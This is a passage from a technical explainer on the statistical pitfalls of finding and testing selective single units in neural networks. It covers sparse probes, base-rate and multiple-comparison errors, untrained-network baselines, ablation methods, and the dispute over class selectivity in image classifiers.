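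A *k*-sparse probe directly limits the number of units with nonzero weights to at most *k*. Choosing those units is difficult because there are so many possible sets. An LSTM with 380 units, like the one in the maze agent, has about 9 million sets of three and 64 billion sets of five. Trying every set is practical only if few units are active. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) describes an agent for the paddle game Pong whose image-processing layers kept their random starting weights. Only three of the 64 units in its first trained layer were active, which leaves seven sets to try. Most networks have far too many sets, so researchers use shortcuts. The simplest is to rank the units by their difference of class means, take the top *k* and train a new probe on those alone. Another is to train a probe on many units, drop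 those with the smallest weights, retrain, and repeat until *k* are left. For small *k*, some algorithms can find a provably best set, given enough time.

Gurnee and colleagues compared several methods on more than 100 features in seven language models. They scored the probes by F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the probe finds. The unit in the worked example would score 0.95. The table gives average F1 scores on test data, using the best layer for each feature and model.

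| How the units were chosen | F1 with one unit | F1 with eight units | Running time (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of class means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Weights of an L1 probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Search for the provably best set | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

For finding one unit, the crudest method does as well as any other and takes a fraction of the time. With eight units, the L1 probe does slightly better, probably because it weighs the units jointly, whereas ranking by class means can pick eight units that carry nearly the same signal. The optimal search does not score highest because it often hit its one-minute time limit, and because it is guaranteed to be optimal only for its training objective, not for F1 on new data.

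However, the methods agree partly because they choose from units already filtered by the same criterion. To save computing time, Gurnee and colleagues first cut each layer to the 1,024 units with the largest difference of class means, and to 50 for the optimal search. This excludes some units that are useful only in combination. Suppose the signals *g* (on the ground) and *b* (ball near) from the earlier example are unrelated. If one unit holds *g* + *b* and another holds *b*, subtracting the second from the first gives *g* exactly. But the second unit's mean activity is the same whether or not the agent is on the ground, so a ranking by class means puts it last.

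Researchers can also use the difference of class means without selecting a single unit. Jaderberg and colleagues plotted this difference for every unit in the hidden state, with one map per feature and units that behave alike placed close together. Such a map shows whether one unit stands out or many respond, which a decision stump cannot show.

Sparse probes are less suited to finding specialised units. In the TabPFN study, Knauer and colleagues found that these probes missed the most selective pairs. This is unsurprising, because a probe for one concept is not penalised for using a unit that also responds to others.

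### Testing whether one unit is enough

Researchers can test directly whether a single unit is enough by using *k*-sparse probes, which are linear probes restricted to *k* units. They choose the best set of *k* units on the training episodes, fit a probe to it, and measure its accuracy on the test episodes. They repeat this for increasing values of *k*, ending with all the units, and plot accuracy against *k*. If the curve is almost flat from *k* = 1, the best single unit predicts the feature almost as well as a linear probe on all the units.

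The height of the flat part matters less than how far it is below the end of the curve. Linear classifiers on the footballers' whole LSTM state scored 0.99 for falls and 0.93 for shooting. A single unit that scored 0.92 would therefore provide almost all the information a linear probe can get about shooting, but would miss a good deal of what one can get about falls.

Probes sometimes keep getting more accurate as they use many more units. Gurnee and colleagues looked for units that distinguish false factual statements from true ones. Probes with few units did poorly, and accuracy kept improving until about 1,024 units, where it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that the probe was detecting a general reaction to unexpected words and that the network had no single feature for falsehood.

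A rising curve can mean that the network spreads one feature over many units, or that the researcher's label combines several features that each have their own unit. Gurnee and colleagues found separate units for different kinds of athlete, so a probe for "athlete" in general needs several of them. In an agent that plays football, separate units for falling forwards and falling backwards would produce the same pattern, with a poor score at *k* = 1 and a good one at *k* = 2. Checking when the units are active can reveal this, since only one of the two would be active in any fall. The check fails when the label requires several things at once. "Living female footballer" could need three units, one for each word, and all three would be active together, as they might be if they shared a single feature.

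If a unit scores well alone, its precision and recall can help show what it represents. High recall with low precision suggests that the unit represents something broader than the label, or several unrelated things, while high precision with low recall suggests something narrower. For example, a unit that is active in half of all falls and at no other time might respond only to falls on the left side.

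A flat curve shows that one unit is enough, but other units may carry the same signal, since adding a second copy doesn't improve a sparse probe's score. To find the copies, the researcher removes the best unit and repeats the search until the score drops. With a hundred identical on-the-ground units, the curve would be perfectly flat from *k* = 1, and the score would hold until the researcher had removed all hundred.

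## What can make a unit look selective when it means little?

A search for the most selective unit always finds one, even in a network that has learned nothing. That unit's score can be high for reasons that have little to do with what the network represents. Most of these reasons are easy to check.

### Rare behaviours

Suppose an agent plays about five minutes of simulated football, or 10,000 time steps, and shoots in 100 of them. A unit is above its threshold in 80 of those 100 steps and in 198 of the other 9,900. Treating every step above the threshold as a shot, and every other step as not a shot, gives 80 + 9,702 = 9,782 correct answers, or 97.8%. A rule that always answers "no" gets 9,900 correct, or 99%.

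| Score | Unit with threshold | Always "no" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 97.8% | 99.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Share of shooting steps caught | 80% | 0% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 29% | no alarms |

Balanced accuracy puts the unit back ahead, but it doesn't show how many of the unit's alarms are false. The unit gives a false alarm on only 2% of the steps without shooting, but there are so many of these steps that false alarms outnumber true detections by more than two to one. If shooting filled a quarter of the steps and the unit's two error rates stayed the same, 93% of its alarms would be right, and its balanced accuracy would still be 0.89. For a rare behaviour, it is therefore worth reporting both balanced accuracy and the share of alarms that are right.

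The same applies to the footballers' scores. Suppose the linear classifier that scored 0.93 for shooting correctly classified 93% of shooting steps and 93% of other steps. If shooting made up 1% of all steps, only about 12% of the steps it labelled as shooting would be shooting.

A decision stump can hide the problem completely, because it predicts the majority class on each side of its threshold. In this example, steps without shooting outnumber steps with shooting by 198 to 80 above the threshold and by 9,702 to 20 below it. The stump therefore predicts "no shot" at every step and scores 99%. The split does reduce the Gini impurity from 0.0198 to 0.0154, so impurity still distinguishes this unit from a useless one. But the accuracy is 99% for both, so every unit in the network would pass the 97% rule.

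The remedy is to weight the classes equally when fitting the stump. If each shooting step counts 99 times, the 80 detections outweigh the 198 false alarms and the stump predicts "yes" above the threshold. In the capture-the-flag study, Jaderberg and colleagues balanced the classes for their linear classifiers, but they don't mention doing so for the stumps. They also plot the activity of their selective units separately for different game situations. This gives some protection, since a unit that passed only because its feature was rare would show heavily overlapping distributions.

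Base rates also complicate the comparison between the full agent, which had four highly selective units, and the simpler agent, which had two. Each agent played its own games against Bot 3, so the same feature may have been common in one set of recordings and rare in the other. Suppose a unit is right 95% of the time when the feature is true and 98% of the time when it is false. If the feature is true in 10% of cases, the unit passes with 97.7% accuracy, but if the feature is true in 40% of cases, the same unit fails with 96.8%.

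This problem affects falls less than shots. Liu and colleagues report that their footballer stayed upright 75% of the time after ten hours of training and kept improving slowly for at least a week. After ten hours, a rule that always answered "upright" would therefore be right about 75% of the time, well below 99%.

### The best of many units

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. A brain scan contains thousands of small volumes, and if an analysis tests each one without correcting for the number of tests, some will pass by chance.

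Searching a hidden state for selective units can turn up matches by chance. With 256 units and 44 features there are 11,264 pairs, and about 560 of them would pass a test at p < 0.05 even if no unit carried any information. In the agents that Wispinski and colleagues trained to judge moving dots, chance cannot explain the 66% of units that were selective for both directions. But a 5% test can produce proportions like the 3.6% for left only and 3.3% for right only even if no units are truly one-sided.

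A simple correction is to divide the significance level by the number of pairs. For the 11,264 pairs, this means requiring p < 0.0000044. The correction protects against mistaking noise for a signal, but the top unit's score is still likely to be too high, because units whose scores were raised by chance in that recording are more likely to be selected. An unbiased score has to come from episodes that were not used to select the unit.

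Researchers may also try several definitions of a behaviour, several recordings or several layers, and publish the combination that looks best, without any statistical correction for these choices. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that inspecting examples by eye invites cherry-picking, intentional or not, and adds to these "researcher degrees of freedom". They also object to treating the behaviour of one unit as representative of the network. A unit picked for having the highest score in the whole hidden state is among the least representative. Plotting the scores of all the units, with the chosen one marked, would show how unusual it is.

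### Neighbouring time steps

The fewer independent moments the recording contains, the more likely the search is to find a unit that looks selective by chance. At 30 milliseconds per step, the 100 shooting steps in the example might be five shots of 0.6 seconds each. A slowly changing unit would have almost the same activity throughout a shot, so the steps would not count as 100 independent moments.

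A noise unit can look selective when a recording contains few independent shots, even if it has many rows. Suppose a recording has 10,000 rows and 256 units, all of them noise unrelated to shooting and to each other. We score each unit by its area under the ROC curve, treating a drop in activity during shots the same as a rise. With 100 independent shooting moments, the best unit will typically score about 0.59, which is too low to look selective. With five shots and activity that stays constant within each, the best unit will typically score about 0.86.

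A standard approximation gives the number of independent observations when two signals are both slow. If *n* is the number of time steps, and *a* and *b* are the correlations of each signal with its own previous value, then

effective number of steps = *n* × (1 − *ab*) / (1 + *ab*)

If a unit's activation and the behaviour each have a correlation of 0.99 from one step to the next, 10,000 steps give only about as much evidence of a link between them as 100 independent steps would. LSTM units are especially likely to change this slowly, since their gates let them hold a value for a long time. A unit could also drift steadily from the start of each game to the end. It would then appear to track anything more common late in a game, such as a flag being away from its base, which can't happen in the opening seconds.

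Shuffling the labels and repeating the search shows how selective the best unit can look by chance, but the shuffle has to preserve how slowly the labels change. Knauer and colleagues could shuffle whole patients because one patient's record doesn't predict the next one's. Shuffling individual time steps would break each five-step or fifty-step event into scattered points and greatly underestimate how well a unit can match the labels by chance. A better method is to pair the unit activity from one game with the labels from another of the same length, search for the best unit again, and repeat this many times. Both signals still change as slowly as before, and a unit that only tracks elapsed time doesn't stand out, because it matches the labels of other games just as well.

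Chance is an unlikely explanation for the units in the DeepMind studies. Jaderberg and colleagues searched 100 five-minute games, which should contain many separate flag carries. With that much data, a unit would not reach 97% accuracy on a reasonably common feature by chance. A chance match is more likely for a behaviour that occurs only a handful of times.

Signals that change slowly also undermine the usual test on held-out data. Liu and colleagues randomly split their sample of 500,000 time steps into training and test sets. The sample held roughly two-thirds of the 750,000 or so steps in the 512 games. If two-thirds of the sample went into training, as in their three-fold cross-validation, about 90% of test steps had a training step within 60 milliseconds, so the training set contained a near-copy of most test steps. Jaderberg and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting the data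 by episode.

It is hard to say how much the random split raised the footballers' scores. A linear classifier has too few weights to memorise hundreds of thousands of moments, but it can pick up relationships that hold only in the recorded games. Pitch size, for example, varied between games but not within them. A multilayer network can memorise more, so part of its advantage on dribbling could come from the split. A single unit with one threshold can memorise hardly anything, so the results for the shooting and on-the-ground units are the least likely to depend on the split.

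The split also makes the results look more precise than they are. For most features, the scores varied by 0.03 or less across the five random splits. But every split drew on the same games, so this variation doesn't show how much the scores would change with new games, let alone with a newly trained player.

### What else happens during a shot

A player can shoot only when the ball is within reach. Suppose that in the earlier recording the ball is near for 1,000 of the 10,000 steps, including all 100 shooting steps. A unit that perfectly tracks "ball near", and has no other information about shooting, is right on every shooting step and wrong on 900 of the other 9,900. Its balanced accuracy for shooting is 0.95, higher than the 0.89 of the unit in the first example. If the ball is near for 3,000 steps, the score is still 0.85.

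The footballers' shooting unit may only be tracking whether the ball is near, since a linear classifier could decode from their LSTM state whether the ball was within two metres, with a balanced accuracy of 0.92. Scoring the unit again on only the steps when the ball is near would test this. Its score would drop to 0.5 if it tracked only whether the ball was near, but would stay above 0.5 if it also carried information about shooting.

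A swinging leg is harder to rule out, since the swing is part of the shot. Separating the two requires comparing shots with other hard kicks rather than with moments when the leg is still. Liu and colleagues labelled passes of at least 5, 10 and 15 metres, so they had the data to test whether the unit responds as strongly to long passes as to shots. If it does, "kicking hard" would be a better name for it.

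Matching in this way controls only for the confounds that a researcher thinks of. It also discards data, which may leave too few cases of a rare behaviour. Some confounds may be inseparable in ordinary play, and the experimenter would then have to stage situations that separate them, such as a leg swing with no ball present.

### Where the label begins and ends

A unit's score also depends on when the label switches on and off. To measure how often players stay upright, Liu and colleagues counted a player as fallen if any body part above the tibia (shin bone) touched the ground, and as upright again only after 10 consecutive timesteps (0.3 seconds) without such contact. By this rule, a player that steadies itself with a hand has fallen.

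If the same rule defined "on the ground" in the search for units, it would favour units that keep signalling contact briefly after it ends. Suppose a player's body touches the ground for 33 steps, about a second, and the label stays on for roughly 43. A unit that tracked contact perfectly would miss the last 10 steps, so it would detect 77% of the labelled steps and have a balanced accuracy of about 0.88. A unit that switched off 0.3 seconds late would look perfect, although it might be a worse guide to whether the player is touching the ground.

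Such a delay would also give the LSTM an advantage over the raw observations, since the classifier trained on the observations had only five consecutive steps to work with. That classifier still scored 0.98, so the player's posture just after losing contact is probably enough to identify a fall. Researchers can check for this effect by shifting the label a few steps in either direction and looking at where the unit's errors occur. Errors clustered at the beginnings and ends of falls suggest a mismatch in how a fall is defined, while errors in the middle of a fall are more serious.

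### Two baselines

A unit that passes all these checks may still only be relaying an input, as the on-the-ground unit and the flag units may be. Researchers can check for this by running the same analysis on the raw inputs, as Liu and colleagues did with their linear classifiers.

That comparison used all the observations together. A fairer baseline for a single unit is a single input, found by the same search with the same kind of threshold. One of the measurements of the body's orientation might separate lying from standing nearly as well as the on-the-ground unit does. If so, the information was already localized in the input, and finding it in one unit would be weak evidence about how training organises a hidden state. This baseline is weaker when the inputs are pixels, because no single pixel reveals much about a moving player, though a few pixels in a status icon could.

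The other baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture and inputs, but with its weights still at their random starting values. Anything a researcher finds there cannot come from training. This baseline matters because random weights preserve much of the information in their input, and some units will respond to a given feature by luck.

Selective units are easy to find by accident when a network is large and its inputs vary in only a few ways. If each unit is a random weighted sum of the inputs, the inputs vary independently and equally along 10 directions, and the feature is one of those directions, the best of 500 units will typically have a correlation of about 0.83 with the feature. With 100 directions, the best correlation drops to about 0.31.

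The raw-input baseline shows whether the feature was easy to read before the network did any processing. The untrained-network baseline shows how much the architecture adds without learning. An untrained recurrent network can add a good deal, because traces of recent inputs persist in its hidden state. The football study used raw inputs and the capture-the-flag study used an untrained network, in both cases as baselines for classifiers that read many units at once. Neither study describes a search for the best single unit in its baseline.

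### Spatial cells in networks that never learned

Research on navigation shows why the untrained baseline is needed. Neuroscientists have found neurons in and around the rat hippocampus that respond to particular aspects of space. Place cells respond at one location, head-direction cells when the animal faces a certain way, border cells near walls, and grid cells at points that form a regular lattice. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks to track position from velocity alone and found units with grid-like, border-like and band-like responses. They suggested that such cells may be a natural way to represent space efficiently.

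Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for spatial units in networks that had not been trained on spatial tasks. They built a virtual laboratory room and recorded what an agent would see in 24 directions from each of 289 locations in a square area, giving 6,936 images. They fed these to three image-recognition networks, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They used two versions of each network, one trained to recognise objects in photographs and one with random weights.

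Luo and colleagues then applied criteria from neuroscience to every unit. To count as border-like, for example, a unit had to score above 0.5 on an index comparing its activity near a wall with its activity in the centre. Many units passed as place, head-direction or border cells, and most responded to a mixture of location, heading and borders. The untrained networks contained such units too. Linear regression could also predict location, heading and distance to the nearest wall from every network, trained or not, with errors well below chance. This worked even when they fitted the regression to only 30% of the locations and tested it on the rest.

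Removing the most strongly spatial units and refitting the regression on the rest hardly changed the errors, even when a large share of these units was removed. Removing the same number of units at random had a similar effect, while removing those with the largest regression weights increased the errors more. The units that looked most spatial were therefore not the ones the decoder relied on most. This result concerns what an outside decoder can extract, since the networks themselves did not have to navigate.

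The result fits the calculation about random units. Every image in this room depends on just three numbers, two for location and one for heading, so among thousands of random units some are bound to peak in one part of the room. One reviewer of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* noted that the walls had distinctive features, which could make the task unusually easy. Rats' spatial cells also keep working in the dark, where a network that only processes images would get no information about location.

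Another reviewer objected that the units matched real cells less well than their labels implied. Only a small minority of units responded to a place regardless of heading, unlike in the hippocampus, and the examples were more weakly tuned than real place cells. The "border cells" seemed to respond to a wall seen from a specific angle. More fundamentally, the reviewer argued that one has to show that the real observations are no better than the control, not just that a control exists. Luo and colleagues replied that they were offering a null hypothesis that claims about special cell types should have to beat, rather than a model of the brain.

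The untrained networks show that passing the criteria is weak evidence that a unit evolved or learned to represent space. They don't show that place cells in rats are accidents, because that depends on a quantitative comparison that Luo and colleagues did not make. They also don't show that Cueva and Wei's units mean little. Luo and colleagues did not test for grid cells, and a network that receives only velocity can't infer its position from an image of the walls. The right control for Cueva and Wei's units is an untrained recurrent network with the same velocity inputs.

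For the equivalent control with the footballers, the researcher would replay the trained player's recorded observations through a copy of the network with random weights, because an untrained player would fall over and never shoot. The researcher would then search that copy for its best shooting and on-the-ground units, and repeat this with many sets of random weights. If the best random units scored nearly as well as the trained ones, training would have done little to make the features readable from one unit. The trained network might still use its units, since learning can exploit a signal that was already present with random weights.

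## How can one test whether a network uses a selective unit?

A unit can pass every test of selectivity and still have no effect on what the network does. To test for an effect, an experimenter has to change the unit's activity and see whether the network's behaviour changes. This reasoning is easiest to follow in networks small enough to work out by hand.

### A perfectly selective unit with no effect

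Suppose an agent has a unit *a* that is 1 when the ball is near and 0 otherwise, and a unit *b* that is 1 when the agent is facing the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent kicks whenever

2*a* + 2*b* − 3 > 0

The sum is 1 when both units are on, −1 when only one is on and −3 when neither is, so the agent kicks only if it is near the ball and facing the goal. A third unit, *k*, is on exactly when the agent kicks, but no other part of the network uses its output.

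In a recording of 1,000 time steps, the ball is near in 800, the agent faces the goal in 100, and both are true in 80. The agent therefore kicks in 80 steps.

| Unit | On during kicks | On at other times | Balanced accuracy for kicking | Kicks left after fixing the unit at 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *k* | 80 of 80 | 0 of 920 | 1.00 | 80 |
| *b* | 80 of 80 | 20 of 920 | 0.99 | 0 |
| *a* | 80 of 80 | 720 of 920 | 0.61 | 0 |

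A search for the most selective unit would pick *k*, but removing *k* does not change the agent's behaviour. Unit *a* predicts kicks only a little better than guessing, yet the agent never kicks without it, because removing *a* leaves 2*b* − 3, which is negative for every value *b* can take.

Unit *a* scores badly only because the ball is nearly always near in this recording. If the ball had been near in 100 steps and the agent had faced the goal in 800, *a* would have scored 0.99 and *b* 0.61 with the same network. Selectivity therefore depends on what happens in the recorded games as well as on the network.

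*Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) gives a more extreme example. Two binary units each have zero mutual information with the correct answer, but together they determine it, because the answer is "yes" when exactly one unit is on and "no" otherwise. If an experimenter fixes either unit at 0, the network's output copies the other unit and is right half the time.

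### Necessity and sufficiency

Another small network has two units, *c* and *d*, that always have the same activity. It kicks whenever

2*c* + 2*d* − 1 > 0

When units *c* and *d* are both on, the sum is 3. Fixing either one at 0 lowers the sum to 1, and the agent still kicks. Fixing both at 0 lowers it to −1, and the agent never kicks. An experimenter who removed only one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that neither affects kicking.

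Ablation tests whether a unit is necessary for a behaviour by removing the unit's contribution and checking whether the behaviour fails. Activation setting tests whether the unit is sufficient by forcing it to a chosen value and checking whether this alone produces the behaviour.

| Unit | Necessary for kicking? | Sufficient for kicking? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *a* | Yes | No, the sum is −1 if *b* is off |
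| *c* | No, *d* is enough | Yes, the sum is 1 even if *d* is off |
| *k* | No | No |

Units *c* and *k* give the same result under ablation. Only setting their activations shows that *c* can cause a kick and *k* cannot, so it is worth running this test on a unit that seems unnecessary before dismissing it.

Whether *a* is sufficient to produce a kick also depends on the situation. Forcing *a* to 1 does nothing when the agent faces away from the goal, but in the 20 steps when it faces the goal with the ball far away, the agent kicks at empty air. Reporting only one of these results would be misleading.

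In their paper on falsifiable research, Leavitt and Morcos recommend making causal predictions rather than merely finding selective units. They praise a study of image generators in which changing certain sets of units controlled whether windows or people appeared in the picture. Finding only that those units were active whenever the picture contained a window would have been much weaker evidence.

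### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

To ablate a unit, an experimenter replaces its activity with a value that carries no information about the current moment. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the unit's average over a recording, and resampled ablation uses the unit's value at another moment, chosen at random. The choice of replacement value can reverse the result. The results for the 80 kicks in the network with *a* and *b* are as follows (the figures for resampling are averages).

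| Ablation | *a*: correct kicks | *a*: kicks at the wrong time | *b*: correct kicks | *b*: kicks at the wrong time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampled | 64 | 16 | 8 | 72 |

The mean of *a* is 0.8, and 2 × 0.8 + 2 − 3 = 0.6, so under mean ablation the agent kicks whenever it faces the goal, with or without a ball. It still makes all 80 correct kicks, so an experimenter who looked only for missing kicks would call *a* unnecessary, even though zero ablation stops all kicking. Under resampling, the agent still kicks about 80 times whichever unit the experimenter ablates, so the damage appears only in the timing of the kicks.

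Whether 0 is a neutral value for a unit depends on how the rest of the network responds to it. Many image classifiers turn negative activities into 0, so their units often have this value. In an LSTM, 0 is in the middle of the range. The on-the-ground unit in the earlier example had an activity between −0.3 and 0.2 whenever the agent was upright, so setting it to 0 gives the rest of the network the signal for "upright". This would be a good test of whether the agent needs the unit during a fall, but it would have little effect at any other time.

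In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues report that mean ablation did significantly more damage than zero ablation to networks trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. A likely reason is that mean ablation can change a unit's activity on more images. For example, if a unit's activity is 0 on 90% of images and 5 on the rest, zero ablation changes it only on the remaining 10%, while mean ablation sets it to 0.5 on every image, a value it never normally takes. However, Amjad and colleagues found a few cases in which networks withstood mean ablation slightly better than zero ablation.

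In an LSTM, the experimenter also has to decide where to intervene and for how long. Setting a unit's output to 0 for one time step leaves its cell state intact, so the old value can return at the next step. Setting the cell state to 0 erases the stored value, but not any copies of the information already in other units. To remove a unit permanently, the experimenter has to repeat the ablation at every step.

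### Activity the network never meets

Training prepares a network for the activity that occurs in normal use, so its response to other activity may have little to do with a unit's usual role. For example, unit *a* is always 0 or 1. If an experimenter sets it to 2, the sum is at least 4 − 3 = 1 and the agent kicks at every step, even when it faces away from the goal. This would make "ball near" look sufficient for kicking. Morcos and colleagues similarly warn that ablating a unit by fixing it at a very unlikely value would probably hurt performance drastically.

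The simplest protection is to use only values within the recorded range. Resampled ablation does this automatically, but it can still create combinations that never occur otherwise. In the network with two identical units, resampling *c* alone will sometimes leave *c* on and *d* off. This mismatch is harmless there, but a larger network could respond to one in ways it never would in play. Forcing a footballer's on-the-ground unit to "down" while every other unit indicates an upright body creates the same kind of conflict. In their work on the counting network, Huang and Chang replaced whole lists of activities with lists recorded from another real image. This makes such conflicts less likely, but the test no longer isolates one unit.

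### Redundancy and backup

If several units carry the same signal, the experimenter has to remove them together. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 256 units form 32,640 pairs and about 2.8 million triples. The experimenter can instead rank the units by how well they predict the behaviour and remove the top two, then the top three and so on, until the behaviour fails. As a control, the experimenter removes the same number of randomly chosen units, because removing enough units of any kind will break a network.

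Ranking by selectivity can still miss a backup. Suppose a unit *m* is on exactly when the ball is near and the agent faces the goal, and a later unit *r* is on when

2*a* + 2*b* − 2*m* − 3 > 0

The agent kicks if either *m* or *r* is on. In normal play, *r* never switches on, because *m* cancels it: with *a*, *b* and *m* all on, the sum is −1. If an experimenter fixes *m* at 0, the sum becomes 1, *r* switches on and the agent kicks as before. The experiment therefore fails to show that *m* normally produces every kick. Recordings of normal play would not reveal *r*'s role, because it is always off, and removing *r* alone does nothing.

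Removing *m* while holding the later units at the values they had before the removal can expose such compensation. With *r* held at 0, the kicks stop. This method measures what *m* contributes directly, while ordinary ablation measures how well the network performs without it, and the two results can be very different.

### The dispute over image classifiers

Several of these problems came up in a dispute about image classifiers that began in 2018. To study memorisation, Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on correctly labelled images and others on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. As they removed more units, the networks that had memorised lost accuracy faster. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that did best on new images withstood removal better than the five that did worst. Networks that did better on new images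 seemed to depend less on any one unit, which raised doubts about the selective units that other researchers had been highlighting.

They tested those units in three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for the ten-class photographs, and a 50-layer one for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the two larger networks, a "unit" was a whole feature map, the responses of one learned filter at every position in the image. They measured each unit's class selectivity, fixed the unit at 0, and recorded how much the network's error on test images increased.

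For the digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. For the ten-class photographs it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units also did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that methods for understanding networks through such units "may be misleading".

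Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They repeated the experiment and also measured how much accuracy each class lost. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the network's last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy by more than 10 points for at least one class.

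Picking the worst of 365 classes has the same problem as picking the best of many units, since some class will always look bad by chance. Each class had 200 test images. If removing a unit changed whether the network was right on 5% of them, with losses and gains equally likely, the worst class would typically lose about 5 points. The losses for youth hostels and waterfalls are much larger. The researchers also used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with 50 test images each. The same calculation for ImageNet gives a worst loss of about 10 points, so a 10-point loss is much weaker evidence of a real effect there.

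Zhou and colleagues used a better control than this calculation. They removed random directions, each a mixture of many units, and again recorded the damage to the most damaged class. Because they selected that class in the same way for units and directions, chance affects both results equally. Removing single units still did more damage to particular classes than removing random directions, which suggests that training had aligned some class-specific information with individual units.

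They also removed units cumulatively, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced performance on a given class. On average, removing five units lowered performance on that class by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. A typical class therefore depended on a fairly small group of units rather than a single one.

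Selectivity seems to be a decent guide to which class a unit helps but a poor guide to how much it helps. The correlation of about 0.22 in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* means that selectivity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the damage. But Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict which class would suffer most, using a unit's selectivity for every class. On units from networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for picking a class at random.

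### Comparing units across layers

Amjad and colleagues traced the original result to pooling units from different layers. Suppose removing two early units with selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2 lowers accuracy by 8 and 10 points respectively, while removing two late units with selectivities of 0.6 and 0.7 lowers it by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, the more selective unit matters more. But across all four, selective units seem to matter less, because late units are both more selective and easier to replace. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

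Amjad and colleagues ranked the units within each layer by selectivity or mutual information and removed many at once, starting from the top or bottom of the ranking. They averaged the results over 35 to 50 networks per setting. In networks that set negative activities to 0, removing the most informative units generally did more damage than removing random ones. The relationship between informativeness and damage was weak in networks with a different activation function and in those trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity during training.

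Their figures also show how much redundancy a layer can have. In one layer of 500 units, 100 of the most informative were enough for full accuracy, but they had to remove about 250 to destroy the network's ability to classify. Testing that layer by removing single units would probably have suggested that none of them mattered. Another layer had only about 70 active units. Removing those left the network unable to classify, while removing all the others had a negligible effect.

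The paradox doesn't fully account for the original result. Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation layer by layer and found no positive relationship in the later layers either. They removed units one at a time, so redundancy could have masked the effect of each removal, and they normally used batch normalisation in their larger networks. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

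### Networks trained to be more or less selective

All these experiments removed units from finished networks. A finished network has learned to work with the units it has, so ablation cannot show whether it needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore controlled selectivity during training, by minimising

classification error − *α* × average selectivity of the units

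A negative *α* discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. Twenty networks were trained for each value, and the output layer was left out because each of its units stands for a class and so has to be selective.

In an 18-layer network trained on a smaller version of ImageNet, lowering the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in the unmodified network, and below about 0.10 it kept falling as selectivity decreased. In a 20-layer network trained on the ten-class photographs, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not reduce accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 reduced accuracy by around 2 points. In the 18-layer network, even the smallest increase in selectivity tested lowered accuracy significantly, and the largest lowered it to about 25%.

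Under the penalty, a network could move its selectivity from single units into mixtures of units, like the rotated pair that carried "on the ground" and "ball near" in the earlier example. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective weighted sum of units. Except in the last two convolutional layers, its selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had not simply rotated their code. In those two layers, the best weighted sum stayed about as selective as before, so the class information was still easy to read along a direction even though single units no longer showed it.

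Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. Their conclusion is about selectivity across the whole network, not whether a particular unit is necessary. Networks can learn to classify well with very little selectivity, but a normally trained network may still use a unit that responds selectively to beds. When Zhou and colleagues removed such a unit, the network became worse at recognising bedrooms. The two results are compatible because a network that learns without selective units has learned a different solution to the same task.

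Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) asked why networks learn selective units if they can do without them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, they followed 50-layer networks through training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers, but stayed high in the last block of layers.

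In tests at several points in training, removing units in order of selectivity did more damage early on than later. But in the early and middle layers, removing random units always did more damage than removing selective ones. Selective units mattered more than random ones only in the last block. These tests measured overall accuracy, so the objection of Zhou and colleagues applies here too.

Ranadive and colleagues also applied a strong penalty on selectivity in the early and middle layers. Networks penalised from the start of training ended up clearly less accurate, while those first trained normally for one epoch did almost as well as unpenalised ones. They suggest that selective units give the network a crude shortcut early in training and remain after it no longer needs them. A strong penalty might instead disrupt the first epoch whatever it targets. Weak penalties did no harm, and strongly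 encouraging selectivity in the first few epochs also reduced accuracy, which fits either explanation.

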